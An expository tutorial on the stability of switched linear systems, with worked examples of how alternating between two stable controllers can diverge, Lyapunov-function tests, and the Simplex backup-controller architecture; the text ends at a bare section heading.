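# Instability of switched systems built from individually stable controllers

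## Switched systems, stability and backup controllers

Switching between two controllers can make a machine move away from its intended resting point without bound, even if each controller alone would bring the machine to rest there.

A *switched* system changes from one law of motion to another while it runs. One example in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) is a car with a manual gearbox. Its speed responds differently to the throttle in each gear, so each gear has its own differential equation, and the driver's gear changes are the switches. Another example, from *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Lin and Antsaklis, 2009), is an air-conditioned room, which warms and cools continuously while the unit goes on and off. Some recent robots and vehicles are also switched systems, in which a neural network steers most of the time and a simpler,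 verified controller takes over near danger. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such designs, one for an inverted pendulum and one for a wheeled rover. Their paper, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warns that alternating between two controllers can produce unstable behavior if the designer does not handle it properly.

### State, plant and closed loop

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers x that, together with the inputs, determines its later motion. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the state of a path-following robot with two numbers, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The *plant* is the system being controlled, here the robot. The *controller* is a rule that computes the plant's inputs u, such as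 forward speed and turning rate, from the state. The plant and controller form the *closed loop*, in which the state alone determines what happens next.

In the linear case the plant obeys x' = Fx + Bu, where x' is the rate of change of x, and the controller is a matrix G with u = Gx. Substituting one into the other gives

x' = (F + BG)x = Ax.

A second controller on the same plant has a different G and so a different A. Each closed loop is called a *mode*, and for linear systems we can study switching between two controllers by studying two matrices. Real robots and vehicles are nonlinear, and a linear equation describes them only near an operating point. But the instability already occurs in linear systems, where we can check it by hand.

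The solution of x' = Ax is x(t) = e^(At)x(0), and its long-run behavior depends on the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. The solution starting at v is e^(λt)v, which shrinks if λ has a negative real part. An imaginary part adds rotation. A *Hurwitz matrix* is one whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts. Every solution decays to zero exactly when A is Hurwitz.

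The decay may take its time to begin. Take the system

x₁' = −x₁ + 10x₂,  x₂' = −2x₂,

whose eigenvalues are −1 and −2, and start it at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. The second component decays as e^(−2t), but while it lasts it feeds the first, which follows x₁(t) = 10(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). This climbs to 2.5 at about t = 0.69 and only then falls. So a state that began at distance 1 from the origin moves out to a distance of about 2.5 before it comes back, although the matrix is Hurwitz.

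The largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2 shows whether this kind of temporary growth can occur. The squared distance |x|² changes at the rate xᵀ(A + Aᵀ)x, so this eigenvalue is the fastest relative rate at which the distance can grow at any instant. The review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) calls it the reactivity and notes that whenever it is positive, some starting states must grow temporarily. In the example it is about 3.5. Growth rarely continues at that pace. *Regime-Switching Volterra Operators* (2026) gives a Hurwitz matrix with an instantaneous rate of about 1.35 but an estimated growth rate of only about 0.44 over a longer stretch, because the state rotates away from the direction of fastest growth. Switching to another mode can interrupt that rotation, which is how alternating between modes becomes dangerous.

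### Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

Distance from the origin can increase while a system like this one is settling to rest, so it is a poor measure of progress. A better measure is a *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the state that is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009) describes V as a generalized energy that the system keeps dissipating, and a lecture from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, compares it to the total fluid in a leaking system. Such a function lets one prove that a system comes to rest without solving its equations.

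For linear systems it is enough to look among quadratic functions V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x. Differentiating along a trajectory gives

V' = (Ax)ᵀPx + xᵀP(Ax) = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

If P satisfies the *Lyapunov equation*

AᵀP + PA = −Q

for some positive definite Q, then V' = −xᵀQx, which is negative away from the origin. For a Hurwitz matrix one can pick any positive definite Q and solve for P, and the answer always comes out positive definite. If A is not Hurwitz, no such pair exists. As Shorten and colleagues point out, a single linear system therefore has a quadratic Lyapunov function exactly when it is stable.

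In the example, V = x₁² + 25x₂² works. Its derivative is

V' = −2x₁² + 20x₁x₂ − 100x₂² = −x₁² − (x₁ − 10x₂)²,

which is negative except at the origin. Along the trajectory above, V falls from 25 to about 7.8 by the time x₁ reaches its peak, even though the distance from the origin has grown two and a half times.

A *sublevel set* of V is the set of states at which V is at most a given number c. An *invariant set* is a set of states that trajectories starting in it never leave. Every sublevel set of a Lyapunov function is invariant, and the proof takes one line:

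V(x(t)) = V(x(0)) + ∫₀ᵗ V'(x(s)) ds ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ c.

The integral cannot be positive, so V cannot rise above its starting value. In the example, the set V ≤ 25 is an ellipse that extends to 5 along the x₁ axis and to 1 along the x₂ axis. The trajectory starts on its edge and stays inside. The disc of radius 1 around the origin is not invariant, because the same trajectory leaves it. The ellipse also limits the temporary growth, because every state at distance 1 from the origin has V ≤ 25, so no trajectory starting there gets further out than 5. Designers of backup controllers use sublevel sets such as this ellipse as regions from which recovery is certain.

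A Lyapunov function can also give a rate of convergence. If V' ≤ −αV for some α > 0, the distance to the origin shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−αt/2). For V = x₁² + 25x₂², the best α is about 0.76, which gives |x(t)| ≤ 5e^(−0.38t)|x(0)|. *Decoupled Functional Central Limit Theorems for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) uses a general method that solves the Lyapunov equation with Q equal to the identity matrix and computes the constant and the rate from the eigenvalues of the solution P. For this example, it gives a constant of about 7.2 and a rate of about 0.056. Both bounds are correct but loose, since the slowest true rate is 1, and they differ only because they use different choices of P.

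### Switching signals

A switched linear system has several matrices A₁, …, Aₘ and a rule for which one applies. The *switching signal* σ is the function of time that gives the number of the active mode, so the system obeys

x' = A_σ(t) x.

The state does not jump at a switch. Where one mode leaves it, the next mode picks it up. If mode 1 runs for a time t₁, then mode 2 for t₂, then mode 1 again for t₃, the state at the end is

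e^(A₁t₃) e^(A₂t₂) e^(A₁t₁) x(0).

Each factor on its own shrinks toward zero as its running time grows. But for short running times, the eigenvalues of A₁ and A₂ give little information about the product, because the eigenvalues of a product of matrices are not in general the products of their eigenvalues. Shorten and colleagues define switching signals to have finitely many switches in any bounded time, which excludes switches that accumulate at a single moment.

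The course notes *Switched systems* distinguish two ways of setting the switching signal σ. In time-driven switching, σ is a function of time, which may be random and may or may not be under the designer's control. In state-driven switching, the state space is divided into regions with one mode each, and the system switches when the state crosses a boundary. A lecture by Peet gives a typical example, a linear plant with three controller gains, one for states within distance 1 of the origin, one for distances between 1 and 2, and one for greater distances. Some rules depend on both time and state, and some have memory. TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* lists hysteresis as an example. The threshold for switching one way differs from the threshold for switching back, so between the two thresholds the active mode depends on where the state came from.

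Stability guarantees also differ in which switching signals they cover. A guarantee under *arbitrary switching* covers every signal, with no limit on the timing or order of switches. Lin and Antsaklis explain that engineers tend to assume arbitrary switching when they do not know the switching logic, and that this assumption is conservative. If a system is stable under arbitrary switching, its designer can choose the logic for performance alone. A guarantee under *restricted switching* covers a smaller class of signals, such as those with a minimum time between switches or those that a particular state-driven rule can generate.

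Each run of a state-driven system produces some signal σ(t), so a proof of stability under arbitrary switching covers every state-driven rule that switches finitely many times in any bounded interval. The converse is false, because a system that switches between two modes may diverge under some contrived signal and still be safe under the rule that a real machine uses.

### Uniform exponential stability

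For a switched system, "stable" needs a definition that deals with all the signals at once. The system is *uniformly exponentially stable* if there are constants K ≥ 1 and κ > 0 such that

|x(t)| ≤ K e^(−κt) |x(0)|

for every starting state, every t ≥ 0 and every switching signal in the class under study. The word "uniformly" refers to the constants, which have to be the same for all the signals. A constant K above 1 leaves room for temporary growth, but it limits that growth once and for all, however many switches occur.

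Bounds for the separate modes do not imply a bound of this kind for the switched system. Suppose each mode alone satisfies the inequality with K = 5. After a switch, the second mode's bound applies from the current state and allows another fivefold increase. Whether the increases compound depends on the matrices and on the switching signal. Stability under arbitrary switching requires every mode to be Hurwitz, since the signal may stay in one mode forever.

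Digital controllers act at fixed sampling times, and for them the natural model is

x(k+1) = A x(k),

where k counts the steps. Decay to zero now requires every eigenvalue of A to have magnitude below 1, and the Lyapunov equation becomes AᵀPA − P = −Q. The switched version is x(k+1) = A_σ(k) x(k), and the definition of uniform exponential stability carries over with k in place of t. So does temporary growth. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) works through a two-dimensional case in which the second component decays as bᵏ while feeding the first through a term q(aᵏ − bᵏ). Sampling the example above once per unit of time gives exactly this form, with q = 10, a = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and b = e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The first component goes from 0 to about 2.3 in a single step, then falls to about 1.2 in the next.

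### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a way to use a controller that nobody has been able to prove stable or safe. This controller, called the *task policy*, is often a neural network and normally controls the plant. The *backup controller* is simpler, and its designers have proved that it can recover the system from a known set of states. The *decision module* monitors the state and switches control between the two. It switches to the backup when a *takeover condition* holds, typically because the task policy's next action would carry the state out of the region from which the backup can recover. It switches back when a *return condition* holds, after the system has recovered.

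The two controllers do not have to do the same job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the backup be simple, verified and able to maintain or recover safety. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined roll and pull maneuver, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

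A Simplex design is a switched system. The plant with the task policy is one mode, the plant with the backup controller is another, and the decision module generates the switching signal σ. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) make this connection explicitly in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. Their switching signal depends on more than the current state, because the task policy regains control only if the predicted next state lies in the safe region and a set time has passed since the takeover. The 2026 design from the same group switches among several backup controllers, each of which adds a mode.

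A design that switches between a task policy and a backup controller differs from the linear systems above because its modes are usually nonlinear and the task policy may not be stable. If the task policy is unstable, stability cannot be guaranteed under arbitrary switching, because one possible switching signal stays in the task policy forever. Even if both modes are stable, switching between them can still cause instability, since a proof about the backup controller applies only while that controller remains active.

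## How alternating between two stable systems can diverge

A pair of 2×2 matrices is enough to show the effect. With semicolons between the rows, they are

A₁ = [−1 10; −100 −1],  A₂ = [−1 100; −10 −1].

Mode 1 obeys x₁' = −x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂' = −100x₁ − x₂. Mode 2 obeys x₁' = −x₁ + 100x₂ and x₂' = −10x₁ − x₂. Both matrices have trace −2 and determinant 1001, so their eigenvalues are −1 ± 31.6i. Under either mode alone, every state spirals clockwise to the origin.

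The example goes back to Branicky's 1995 MIT doctoral thesis, *Studies in Hybrid Systems*. The matrix entries there are one-tenth of those above, so the system follows the same paths ten times more slowly. TU Delft teaches the example with the larger entries.

### One revolution by quarter turns

The two modes differ only in the direction in which their spirals are stretched. Without the −1 entries, mode 1 would keep 10x₁² + x₂² constant, so the state would follow an ellipse √10 ≈ 3.16 times as long in the x₂ direction as in the x₁ direction. Mode 2 would keep x₁² + 10x₂² constant, which gives the same ellipse rotated by 90°. The −1 entries shrink both ellipses by the factor e^(−t) without changing their shape. A quarter turn, from one axis to the next, takes (π/2)/31.6 ≈ 0.0497 seconds in both modes, and over that time e^(−t) falls to 0.951.

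Now let mode 1 act where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs (quadrants 2 and 4) and mode 2 act where they have the same sign (quadrants 1 and 3). One revolution from the state (1, 0) goes as follows.

| Quarter turn | Active mode | Time at the end (s) | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrant 4 | 1 | 0.050 | (0, −3.01) |
| Quadrant 3 | 2 | 0.099 | (−9.05, 0) |
| Quadrant 2 | 1 | 0.149 | (0, 27.2) |
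| Quadrant 1 | 2 | 0.199 | (82.0, 0) |

Each quarter turn starts at the narrow end of an ellipse and finishes at the long end, so it multiplies the distance from the origin by √10 × 0.951 ≈ 3.0. A full revolution multiplies it by about 82. After twenty quarter turns, which take just under one second, the distance has grown by a factor of 3.7 billion. Every nonzero starting state diverges this way because the state keeps rotating and soon reaches an axis. In Branicky's slower version, a trajectory that starts 1.4 millionths of a unit from the origin is nearly 7,000 units away after ten seconds.

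This rule is so effective because, as one mode rotates the state out of a quadrant where it increases |x|, the rule switches to the mode that increases |x| in the next quadrant. In mode 1, half the rate of change of |x|² is −|x|² − 90x₁x₂, which is positive over most of quadrants 2 and 4. In mode 2, it is −|x|² + 90x₁x₂, which is positive over most of quadrants 1 and 3.

If the two modes swap quadrants, each quarter turn goes from the long end of an ellipse to the narrow end and multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.951/√10 ≈ 0.30. After a full revolution, less than one percent of the starting distance remains, compared with 82 percent under either mode alone. Switching between the same two controllers in this way therefore speeds up convergence.

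Switching on a fixed schedule, without measuring the state, can also cause divergence. If the mode changes every T = 0.0497 seconds, the product e^(A₂T)e^(A₁T) is a diagonal matrix with entries −9.05 and −0.0905. Any state with a nonzero x₁ component therefore eventually grows ninefold with every two switches, even though both eigenvalues of each factor have magnitude 0.951.

### Two position controllers for one mass

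The running pair needs a plant with two inputs, since the two matrices differ in both rows. A more ordinary plant, with one input, behaves the same way. Take a mass of 1 with friction coefficient 0.1 and an actuator that applies a force u:

y'' = −0.1y' + u,

where y is the distance from the rest position. The soft controller applies u = −y and the stiff one u = −9y, so they act like springs of stiffness 1 and 9. Either one alone makes the mass oscillate and settle. From one pass through the rest position to the next, the mass loses about 15 percent of its speed under the soft controller and 5 percent under the stiff one.

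Suppose the soft controller acts while the mass moves away from the rest position and the stiff controller acts while it returns. The mass leaves the rest position at speed 1 and stops at a distance of 0.93. The stiff controller then pulls it back, and it passes the rest position at speed 2.71. This half oscillation takes about 2.05 seconds. After ten half oscillations, or about 20 seconds, the speed is about 21,000 times its starting value.

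The extra energy comes from the actuator. A spring of stiffness k stretched by y stores energy ky²/2. At the turning point the mass is still and all the energy is in the spring, so changing the stiffness from 1 to 9 multiplies the energy by nine. Switching back to the soft controller at the rest position removes no energy, because neither spring stores any there. Without friction the speed would triple every half oscillation, and friction reduces that by only about a tenth. Lin and Antsaklis similarly describe divergence under switching between stable modes as a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switching adds.

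With the opposite rule, stiff on the way out and soft on the way back, the actuator removes energy at each turning point, and the speed falls to 0.30 of its previous value every half oscillation. Each controller would pass tests on its own in both cases, so such tests could not be used to distinguish the two rules.

### When the average of the modes is unstable

Stable modes can also diverge together in a way that needs no careful timing. Take

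B₁ = [−1 4; 0 −1],  B₂ = [−1 0; 4 −1].

Both matrices have −1 as their only eigenvalue, so either mode alone allows only temporary growth. This growth is possible because the second component feeds into the first in mode B₁, and the first feeds into the second in mode B₂.

Very fast switching keeps both components fed. Over a short time h, the matrix e^(Bh) is close to I + Bh, where I is the identity matrix. Running B₂ and then B₁ for a time h each therefore gives

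e^(B₁h)e^(B₂h) ≈ I + (B₁ + B₂)h,

which is what the average matrix (B₁ + B₂)/2 would do in a time 2h. The error is of order h², so over a fixed stretch of time it vanishes as the switching gets faster. The average here is [−1 2; 2 −1], with eigenvalues −3 and +1. A state with equal components grows as e^t under it, because each component gains at rate 2 from the other and loses at rate 1 by its own decay.

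For this pair we can also work out what happens at slower switching. If each mode runs for a time T in turn, the long-run exponential growth rate is exactly

ln(2T + √(1 + 4T²))/T − 1.

This is 0.99 for T = 0.1, 0.44 for T = 1 and −0.17 for T = 3. It changes sign at about T = 2.18, so equal alternation diverges for every T below that value and converges for every T above it.

The same reasoning works for unequal shares of time. If mode B₂ runs for a fraction w of the time and B₁ for the rest, fast switching approximates the weighted average (1 − w)B₁ + wB₂. Shorten and colleagues state more generally that switching can bring the system arbitrarily close to any state reachable with averages of the modes, even if the weights vary with time. Stability under arbitrary switching therefore requires every weighted average to be Hurwitz. This gives a quick first test for a design that switches between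 controllers. If some average is not Hurwitz, a decision module that switches fast enough, in the proportions of that average, will destabilize the plant.

Passing the test is not enough, as the running pair demonstrates. Its weighted averages are

(1 − w)A₁ + wA₂ = [−1 10+90w; −(100−90w) −1],

and for every w between 0 and 1 the eigenvalues have real part −1. The equal average, [−1 55; −55 −1], is a plain circular spiral toward the origin, so very fast equal switching between the two modes is harmless. With a clock that gives both modes the same running time, divergence first appears at intervals of about 0.019 seconds and stops at about 0.080 seconds, with the worst case near the quarter turn at 0.050. Similar bands recur at longer intervals. The mass with two controllers is of the same kind, since averaging the two springs only gives another spring with a stiffness between 1 and 9.

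Morris (2025), in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, explains that for systems with two state variables, one can establish stability under all switching signals by checking only constant mixtures of the modes and simple periodic signals. With four state variables, Morris constructs a system that is stable under every periodic signal but not under all signals.

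For some systems, though, checking the averages is enough to determine stability under arbitrary switching. The off-diagonal entries of B₁ and B₂ are never negative, so a state that starts with non-negative components keeps them non-negative. Gurvits, Shorten and Mason, in *On the Stability of Switched Positive Linear Systems*, prove that any finite set of 2×2 matrices of this kind is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when all its averages are Hurwitz. If we replace the 4 in both matrices by a positive number c, the largest eigenvalue among all the averages is −1 + c/2, so the system is stable under every switching signal when c is below 2. The equivalence fails in higher dimensions.

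### Why one state variable is not enough

A linear system with a single state variable cannot diverge in either way. Its modes are x' = a₁x and x' = a₂x with a₁ and a₂ both negative. If mode 1 has run for a total time T₁ and mode 2 for a total time T₂, then

x(t) = e^(a₁T₁ + a₂T₂) x(0),

however many switches there were and in whatever order. The exponent is negative, and the state shrinks at least as fast as it would in the slower mode alone. No direction of growth exists for a switch to exploit, and any average of two negative numbers is negative.

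The argument depends on rearranging the factors so that all the time in one mode comes first, which is possible if the matrices commute (A₁A₂ = A₂A₁). Lin and Antsaklis show that stable modes with commuting matrices remain stable under arbitrary switching, in any number of dimensions. The two matrices in the running example do not commute, since the upper left entry of A₁A₂ is −99 and that of A₂A₁ is −9,999.

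Shorten and colleagues note that a system switching slowly between stable modes remains stable, even if the modes' matrices don't commute, provided each mode runs long enough each time for its decay to outweigh its temporary growth.

### Switching unstable modes into stability

Both mechanisms can also make a switched system converge when neither of its modes does. Changing the −1 entries of the running pair to +1 makes the eigenvalues 1 ± 31.6i, so each mode alone spirals outward. If the system uses mode 1 in quadrants 1 and 3 and mode 2 in quadrants 2 and 4, each quarter turn multiplies the distance from the origin by e^(0.0497)/√10 ≈ 0.33.

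The diagonal matrices [1 0; 0 −3] and [−3 0; 0 1] illustrate averaging. Each makes one component of the state grow and the other shrink. If the system alternates between these two modes, spending time T in each, every component is multiplied by e^T in one mode and e^(−3T) in the other, for a net factor of e^(−2T) per cycle.

A task policy that is unstable by itself may still be part of a stable design. The stability proof has to cover both controllers and the switching rule, and changing the rule can invalidate the proof.

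### Divergence without a jump in the vector field

In the running pair, the velocity of the state jumps at every switch. At (0, 1), for instance, the velocity is (10, −1) in mode 1 and (100, −1) in mode 2. For the mass with two controllers, the force jumps to nine times its size at each turning point. These examples do not show whether switching can also cause divergence without such jumps, when the controllers agree at the switching boundary.

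With two state variables and two zones, a continuous switched system built from stable linear modes is stable. Carmona, Freire and colleagues (2005), in *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems*, illustrate this with two modes equivalent to a mass with friction 1 and a spring of stiffness 1 or 25. If one spring acts on each side of the rest position, both exert zero force at the boundary, so the dynamics are continuous. The mass then completes each half oscillation under a single controller and returns to the rest position slower than it left. Following an example in Branicky's *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (1998), they also give a discontinuous rule that changes mode every eighth of a turn, under which the oscillation grows by about 4 percent per half turn. Using the soft spring on the way out and the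 stiff one on the way back makes it grow much faster, by a factor of about 2.3 per half turn.

Branicky's thesis gives a safe switching rule for the pair of modes in the running example, and this rule also relies on half turns. Mode 1 runs on one side of a line through the origin and mode 2 on the other. Half a turn in either mode takes a state x on the line to −0.905x, which is on the same line but closer to the origin, whatever the shape of the ellipse.

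This protection disappears with three state variables. Carmona and colleagues study systems with one matrix for x ≥ 0 and another for x < 0. The matrices differ only in the column that multiplies x, so both modes give the same velocity on the boundary x = 0. Each mode has a plane in which the state spirals slowly toward the origin, and states outside that plane approach it more quickly. A trajectory therefore heads for one plane while x is negative and the other while x is positive. If the two planes are tilted relative to each other, the trajectory can return to the boundary further from the origin than it left.

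The proof uses the fact that scaling a starting state by a positive number scales the whole trajectory, so all states on one half-line of the boundary return to the boundary on a single half-line. Under the paper's assumptions, exactly one half-line returns to itself, and the trajectories from it sweep out a cone that attracts nearby trajectories. On the cone, each circuit multiplies the distance from the origin by a fixed number. The paper shows that this number can be below 1, equal to 1 or above 1, even though both matrices are Hurwitz.

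Their formulas make it easy to build a numerical case. Let the matrix for x ≥ 0 have eigenvalues −1 and −0.1 ± i, and the matrix for x < 0 have eigenvalues −9 and −0.1 ± 9i. In the form they use, the matrices are

A⁺ = [−1.2 −1 0; 1.21 0 −1; −1.01 0 0],

A⁻ = [−9.2 −1 0; 82.81 0 −1; −729.09 0 0].

A trajectory that starts at (0, 1, −0.964) spends 0.27 seconds in the zone x < 0 and 3.90 seconds in the zone x > 0. It then returns to the boundary on the same half-line from the origin where it started, but 3.37 times as far out. The next circuit multiplies the distance by 3.37 again.

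In mechanical engineering, *Model order reduction of piecewise linear mechanical systems using invariant cones* (2026) uses such cones to study stability on a surface of lower dimension than the full state space, and extends the theory to trajectories that cross the boundary several times per cycle. Designers can remove the jolt of a handover by making two controllers agree at the switching boundary, but the three-dimensional example shows that the closed loop can still diverge.

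## Common Lyapunov functions and stability under any switching

Each mode of the running pair has its own quadratic Lyapunov function, 10x₁² + x₂² for mode 1 and x₁² + 10x₂² for mode 2. Each function decreases in its own mode but can increase in the other. At (1, 1), for instance, mode 2 increases 10x₁² + x₂² at a rate of 1,958. A *common Lyapunov function* is a single function V that decreases in every mode. If one exists, no switching signal can make the system diverge.

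The proof is short. Suppose V is a Lyapunov function for every mode, with V' ≤ −αV in each for some α > 0. Between switches, V falls at least as fast as e^(−αt), and it does not jump at a switch because the state does not. Therefore

V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) V(x(0))

for every switching signal, however many switches it has. If V = xᵀPx and the eigenvalues of P lie between p_min and p_max, it follows that

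|x(t)| ≤ √(p_max/p_min) e^(−αt/2) |x(0)|,

which is uniform exponential stability. Unlike the separate bounds for each mode, this one cannot compound at switches. Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, notes that a common rate comes for free when the number of modes is finite, since one can take the slowest.

### Searching for a quadratic function

For linear modes and V = xᵀPx, the condition is that P is positive definite and

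AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ is negative definite for every i.

Engineers call these *linear matrix inequalities* because the unknown entries of P appear only linearly. If two matrices P satisfy them, so does every weighted average of the two. The solutions therefore form a convex set, which standard convex optimization software can search efficiently.

The software can also prove that the set is empty. Shorten and colleagues give the criterion: no P exists exactly when there are symmetric matrices X₁, …, Xₘ, not all zero and with no negative eigenvalues, such that

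Σ (AᵢXᵢ + XᵢAᵢᵀ) = 0.

Such matrices rule out P. Multiplying the sum by P and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) gives the sum of the traces of (AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)Xᵢ. This total would be negative if P satisfied the inequalities, but it is zero.

For the running pair, one such certificate is

X₁ = [45 −1; −1 45],  X₂ = [45 1; 1 45].

Then A₁X₁ + X₁A₁ᵀ = [−110 −4048; −4048 110], and the corresponding matrix for mode 2 is its negative. The two matrices sum to zero, so the modes have no common quadratic Lyapunov function.

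They have no common Lyapunov function of any other kind either. One revolution under the destabilizing rule multiplies the distance from the origin by a factor r of about 82, so a trajectory that starts at (r⁻ⁿ, 0) reaches (1, 0) after n revolutions. A common function V would decrease along this trajectory, so V(r⁻ⁿ, 0) would be greater than V(1, 0), which is positive, for every n. But the starting points approach the origin as n grows, and since V is continuous and zero at the origin, V(r⁻ⁿ, 0) would also have to approach zero, which is a contradiction.

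The modes would have a common quadratic Lyapunov function if they decayed fast enough. If we replace the −1 entries in both matrices with −d, x₁² + x₂² is a common Lyapunov function when d > 45. When d ≤ 45, a certificate like the one above rules out every quadratic function.

### Commuting and triangular modes

A solver gives a P or a certificate but little insight into why. For some families of matrices, the structure alone guarantees a common function. The simplest case is that of stable modes whose matrices commute, which earlier we saw to be stable by rearranging the running times. Narendra and Balakrishnan found a way to construct P for them, which Liberzon sets out. For two modes, solve

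A₁ᵀP₁ + P₁A₁ = −I,  A₂ᵀP₂ + P₂A₂ = −P₁

in that order. The second equation makes xᵀP₂x a Lyapunov function for mode 2. For mode 1, write the solution of the second equation as P₂ = ∫₀^∞ e^(A₂ᵀt) P₁ e^(A₂t) dt. Since A₁ commutes with e^(A₂t), it can move past the exponentials, and

A₁ᵀP₂ + P₂A₁ = ∫₀^∞ e^(A₂ᵀt) (A₁ᵀP₁ + P₁A₁) e^(A₂t) dt = −∫₀^∞ e^(A₂ᵀt) e^(A₂t) dt,

which is negative definite. With more modes, one solves one more equation for each, putting the previous P on the right-hand side.

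The matrices A₁ = [−1 4; 0 −1] and A₂ = [−1 −4; 0 −1] commute. Solving A₁ᵀP₁ + P₁A₁ = −I gives P₁ = [0.5 1; 1 4.5], and solving A₂ᵀP₂ + P₂A₂ = −P₁ gives P₂ = [0.25 0; 0 2.25]. Multiplying P₂ by 4 gives the common Lyapunov function V = x₁² + 9x₂². Its rates of change along the two systems are −2x₁² ± 8x₁x₂ − 18x₂², both negative away from the origin.

Commuting is more than we need. Suppose every mode has the upper triangular form [−a b; 0 −d], with a and d positive but different from mode to mode. The second component then decays without any influence from the first. It may feed the first component, but it gets nothing back, so the loop of mutual amplification in the earlier examples cannot form. The function V = x₁² + qx₂² changes at the rate

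−2ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ − 2dqx₂²,

which is negative once q > b²/(4ad). A large enough q satisfies this for all the modes at once. In higher dimensions the same argument gives a sum of weighted squares, with each weight large enough compared with the ones before it. It is also sufficient that one change of coordinates makes all the matrices triangular. Such a change always exists for commuting matrices.

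### A condition in terms of commutators

It can be hard to tell whether suitable coordinates exist. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, give a test that uses only the original matrices. It relies on the *commutator* [A, B] = AB − BA, which measures how much the order of two modes matters. Over a short time h,

e^(Ah)e^(Bh) − e^(Bh)e^(Ah) ≈ h²[A, B].

The *Lie algebra* generated by the modes is the set of all matrices that can be built from them by adding, scaling and taking commutators. It is *solvable* if repeatedly replacing the set with the commutators of its members, along with their sums and multiples, leaves only the zero matrix after finitely many rounds. Triangular matrices always generate a solvable Lie algebra, because the commutator of two of them has zeros on its diagonal, and each further round moves the nonzero entries further from the diagonal.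 Conversely, Lie's theorem shows that one change of coordinates, possibly a complex one, makes all the matrices of a solvable Lie algebra triangular. The argument for triangular modes then gives a common quadratic Lyapunov function. Liberzon and colleagues conclude that a switched system is uniformly exponentially stable under arbitrary switching if its modes are stable and generate a solvable Lie algebra.

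Their result also applies near the operating point of a nonlinear system. If the linearized modes have a common quadratic Lyapunov function, as they do when their Lie algebra is solvable, the same function decreases along trajectories of the nonlinear modes in some neighborhood of the origin.

The pair from the discussion of averages, B₁ = [−1 4; 0 −1] and B₂ = [−1 0; 4 −1], fails the test. Its commutator is [16 0; 0 −16]. The commutator of that matrix with B₁ is [0 128; 0 0], and with B₂ it is [0 0; −128 0]. Further rounds give only multiples of these three matrices, so the process never reaches zero.

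But failing the test does not imply instability. If we replace the 4 in both matrices by 1, the commutators generate the same Lie algebra, yet x₁² + x₂² is now a common Lyapunov function. The Lie algebra does not measure how strong the coupling is compared with the decay.

Agrachev and Liberzon (2001), in *Lie-algebraic stability criteria for switched systems*, show that stability still follows if the Lie algebra is a solvable part plus a part that generates only rotation-like motions, which stay bounded. For example, modes in three dimensions might rotate the state about different axes while shrinking it. These modes do not commute, but |x|² decreases in all of them. If a Lie algebra does not have this form, some set of stable matrices generates it and becomes unstable under some switching, so any sharper criterion has to use the sizes of the matrix entries.

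### The Shorten–Narendra test

Shorten and Narendra found an eigenvalue test for two modes with two state variables. Two 2×2 Hurwitz matrices A₁ and A₂ have a common quadratic Lyapunov function exactly when neither A₁A₂ nor A₁A₂⁻¹ has a negative real eigenvalue.

One direction is easy to prove. If P satisfies the inequality for A, it also satisfies it for A⁻¹, since

(A⁻¹)ᵀ(AᵀP + PA)A⁻¹ = PA⁻¹ + (A⁻¹)ᵀP.

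A common P for A₁ and A₂ therefore works for every weighted average of A₁ and A₂ and for every weighted average of A₁ and A₂⁻¹, so all of these averages are Hurwitz. If A₁A₂⁻¹ had a negative eigenvalue −μ, then A₁ + μA₂ would be singular, and so would a weighted average of A₁ and A₂, which is impossible because Hurwitz matrices are invertible. The same argument with A₂⁻¹ in place of A₂ shows that A₁A₂ has no negative eigenvalue. Both results hold in any dimension. It is harder to prove the converse for two state variables, that a common P exists if neither product has a negative eigenvalue.

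We can apply the test to the mass with a soft controller of stiffness 1 and a stiff one of stiffness 9. With friction f, position y and velocity v, the matrices are

A₁ = [0 1; −1 −f],  A₂ = [0 1; −9 −f].

Averaging them gives springs of intermediate stiffness, which are all stable, so A₁A₂⁻¹ passes. The other product is

A₁A₂ = [−9 −f; 9f f²−1],

with trace f² − 10 and determinant 9. Its eigenvalues are real and negative when f² − 10 ≤ −6, that is, when f ≤ 2. The two controllers therefore have a common quadratic function exactly when the friction exceeds 2. For general stiffnesses k₁ < k₂, the same calculation gives f > √k₂ − √k₁. At the friction of 0.1 used earlier the test fails by a wide margin, as it must for a system that diverges. At f = 3, one common function is

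V = 6y² + 3yv + v².

It changes at the rate −3y² + yv − 3v² under the soft controller and −27y² − 15yv − 3v² under the stiff one. Both rates are negative everywhere except at the origin, so with this much friction, no switching between the controllers can destabilize the mass.

Part of the test extends to plants with any number of state variables. Shorten and colleagues report that if A₁ − A₂ has rank one, a common quadratic function exists exactly when A₁A₂ has no negative real eigenvalue. Two linear controllers that share a single actuator satisfy the rank condition because their closed loops differ only in how the state determines that one input. With several controllers and two state variables, all the modes have a common quadratic function if every three of them do.

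### Stable pairs without a common quadratic function

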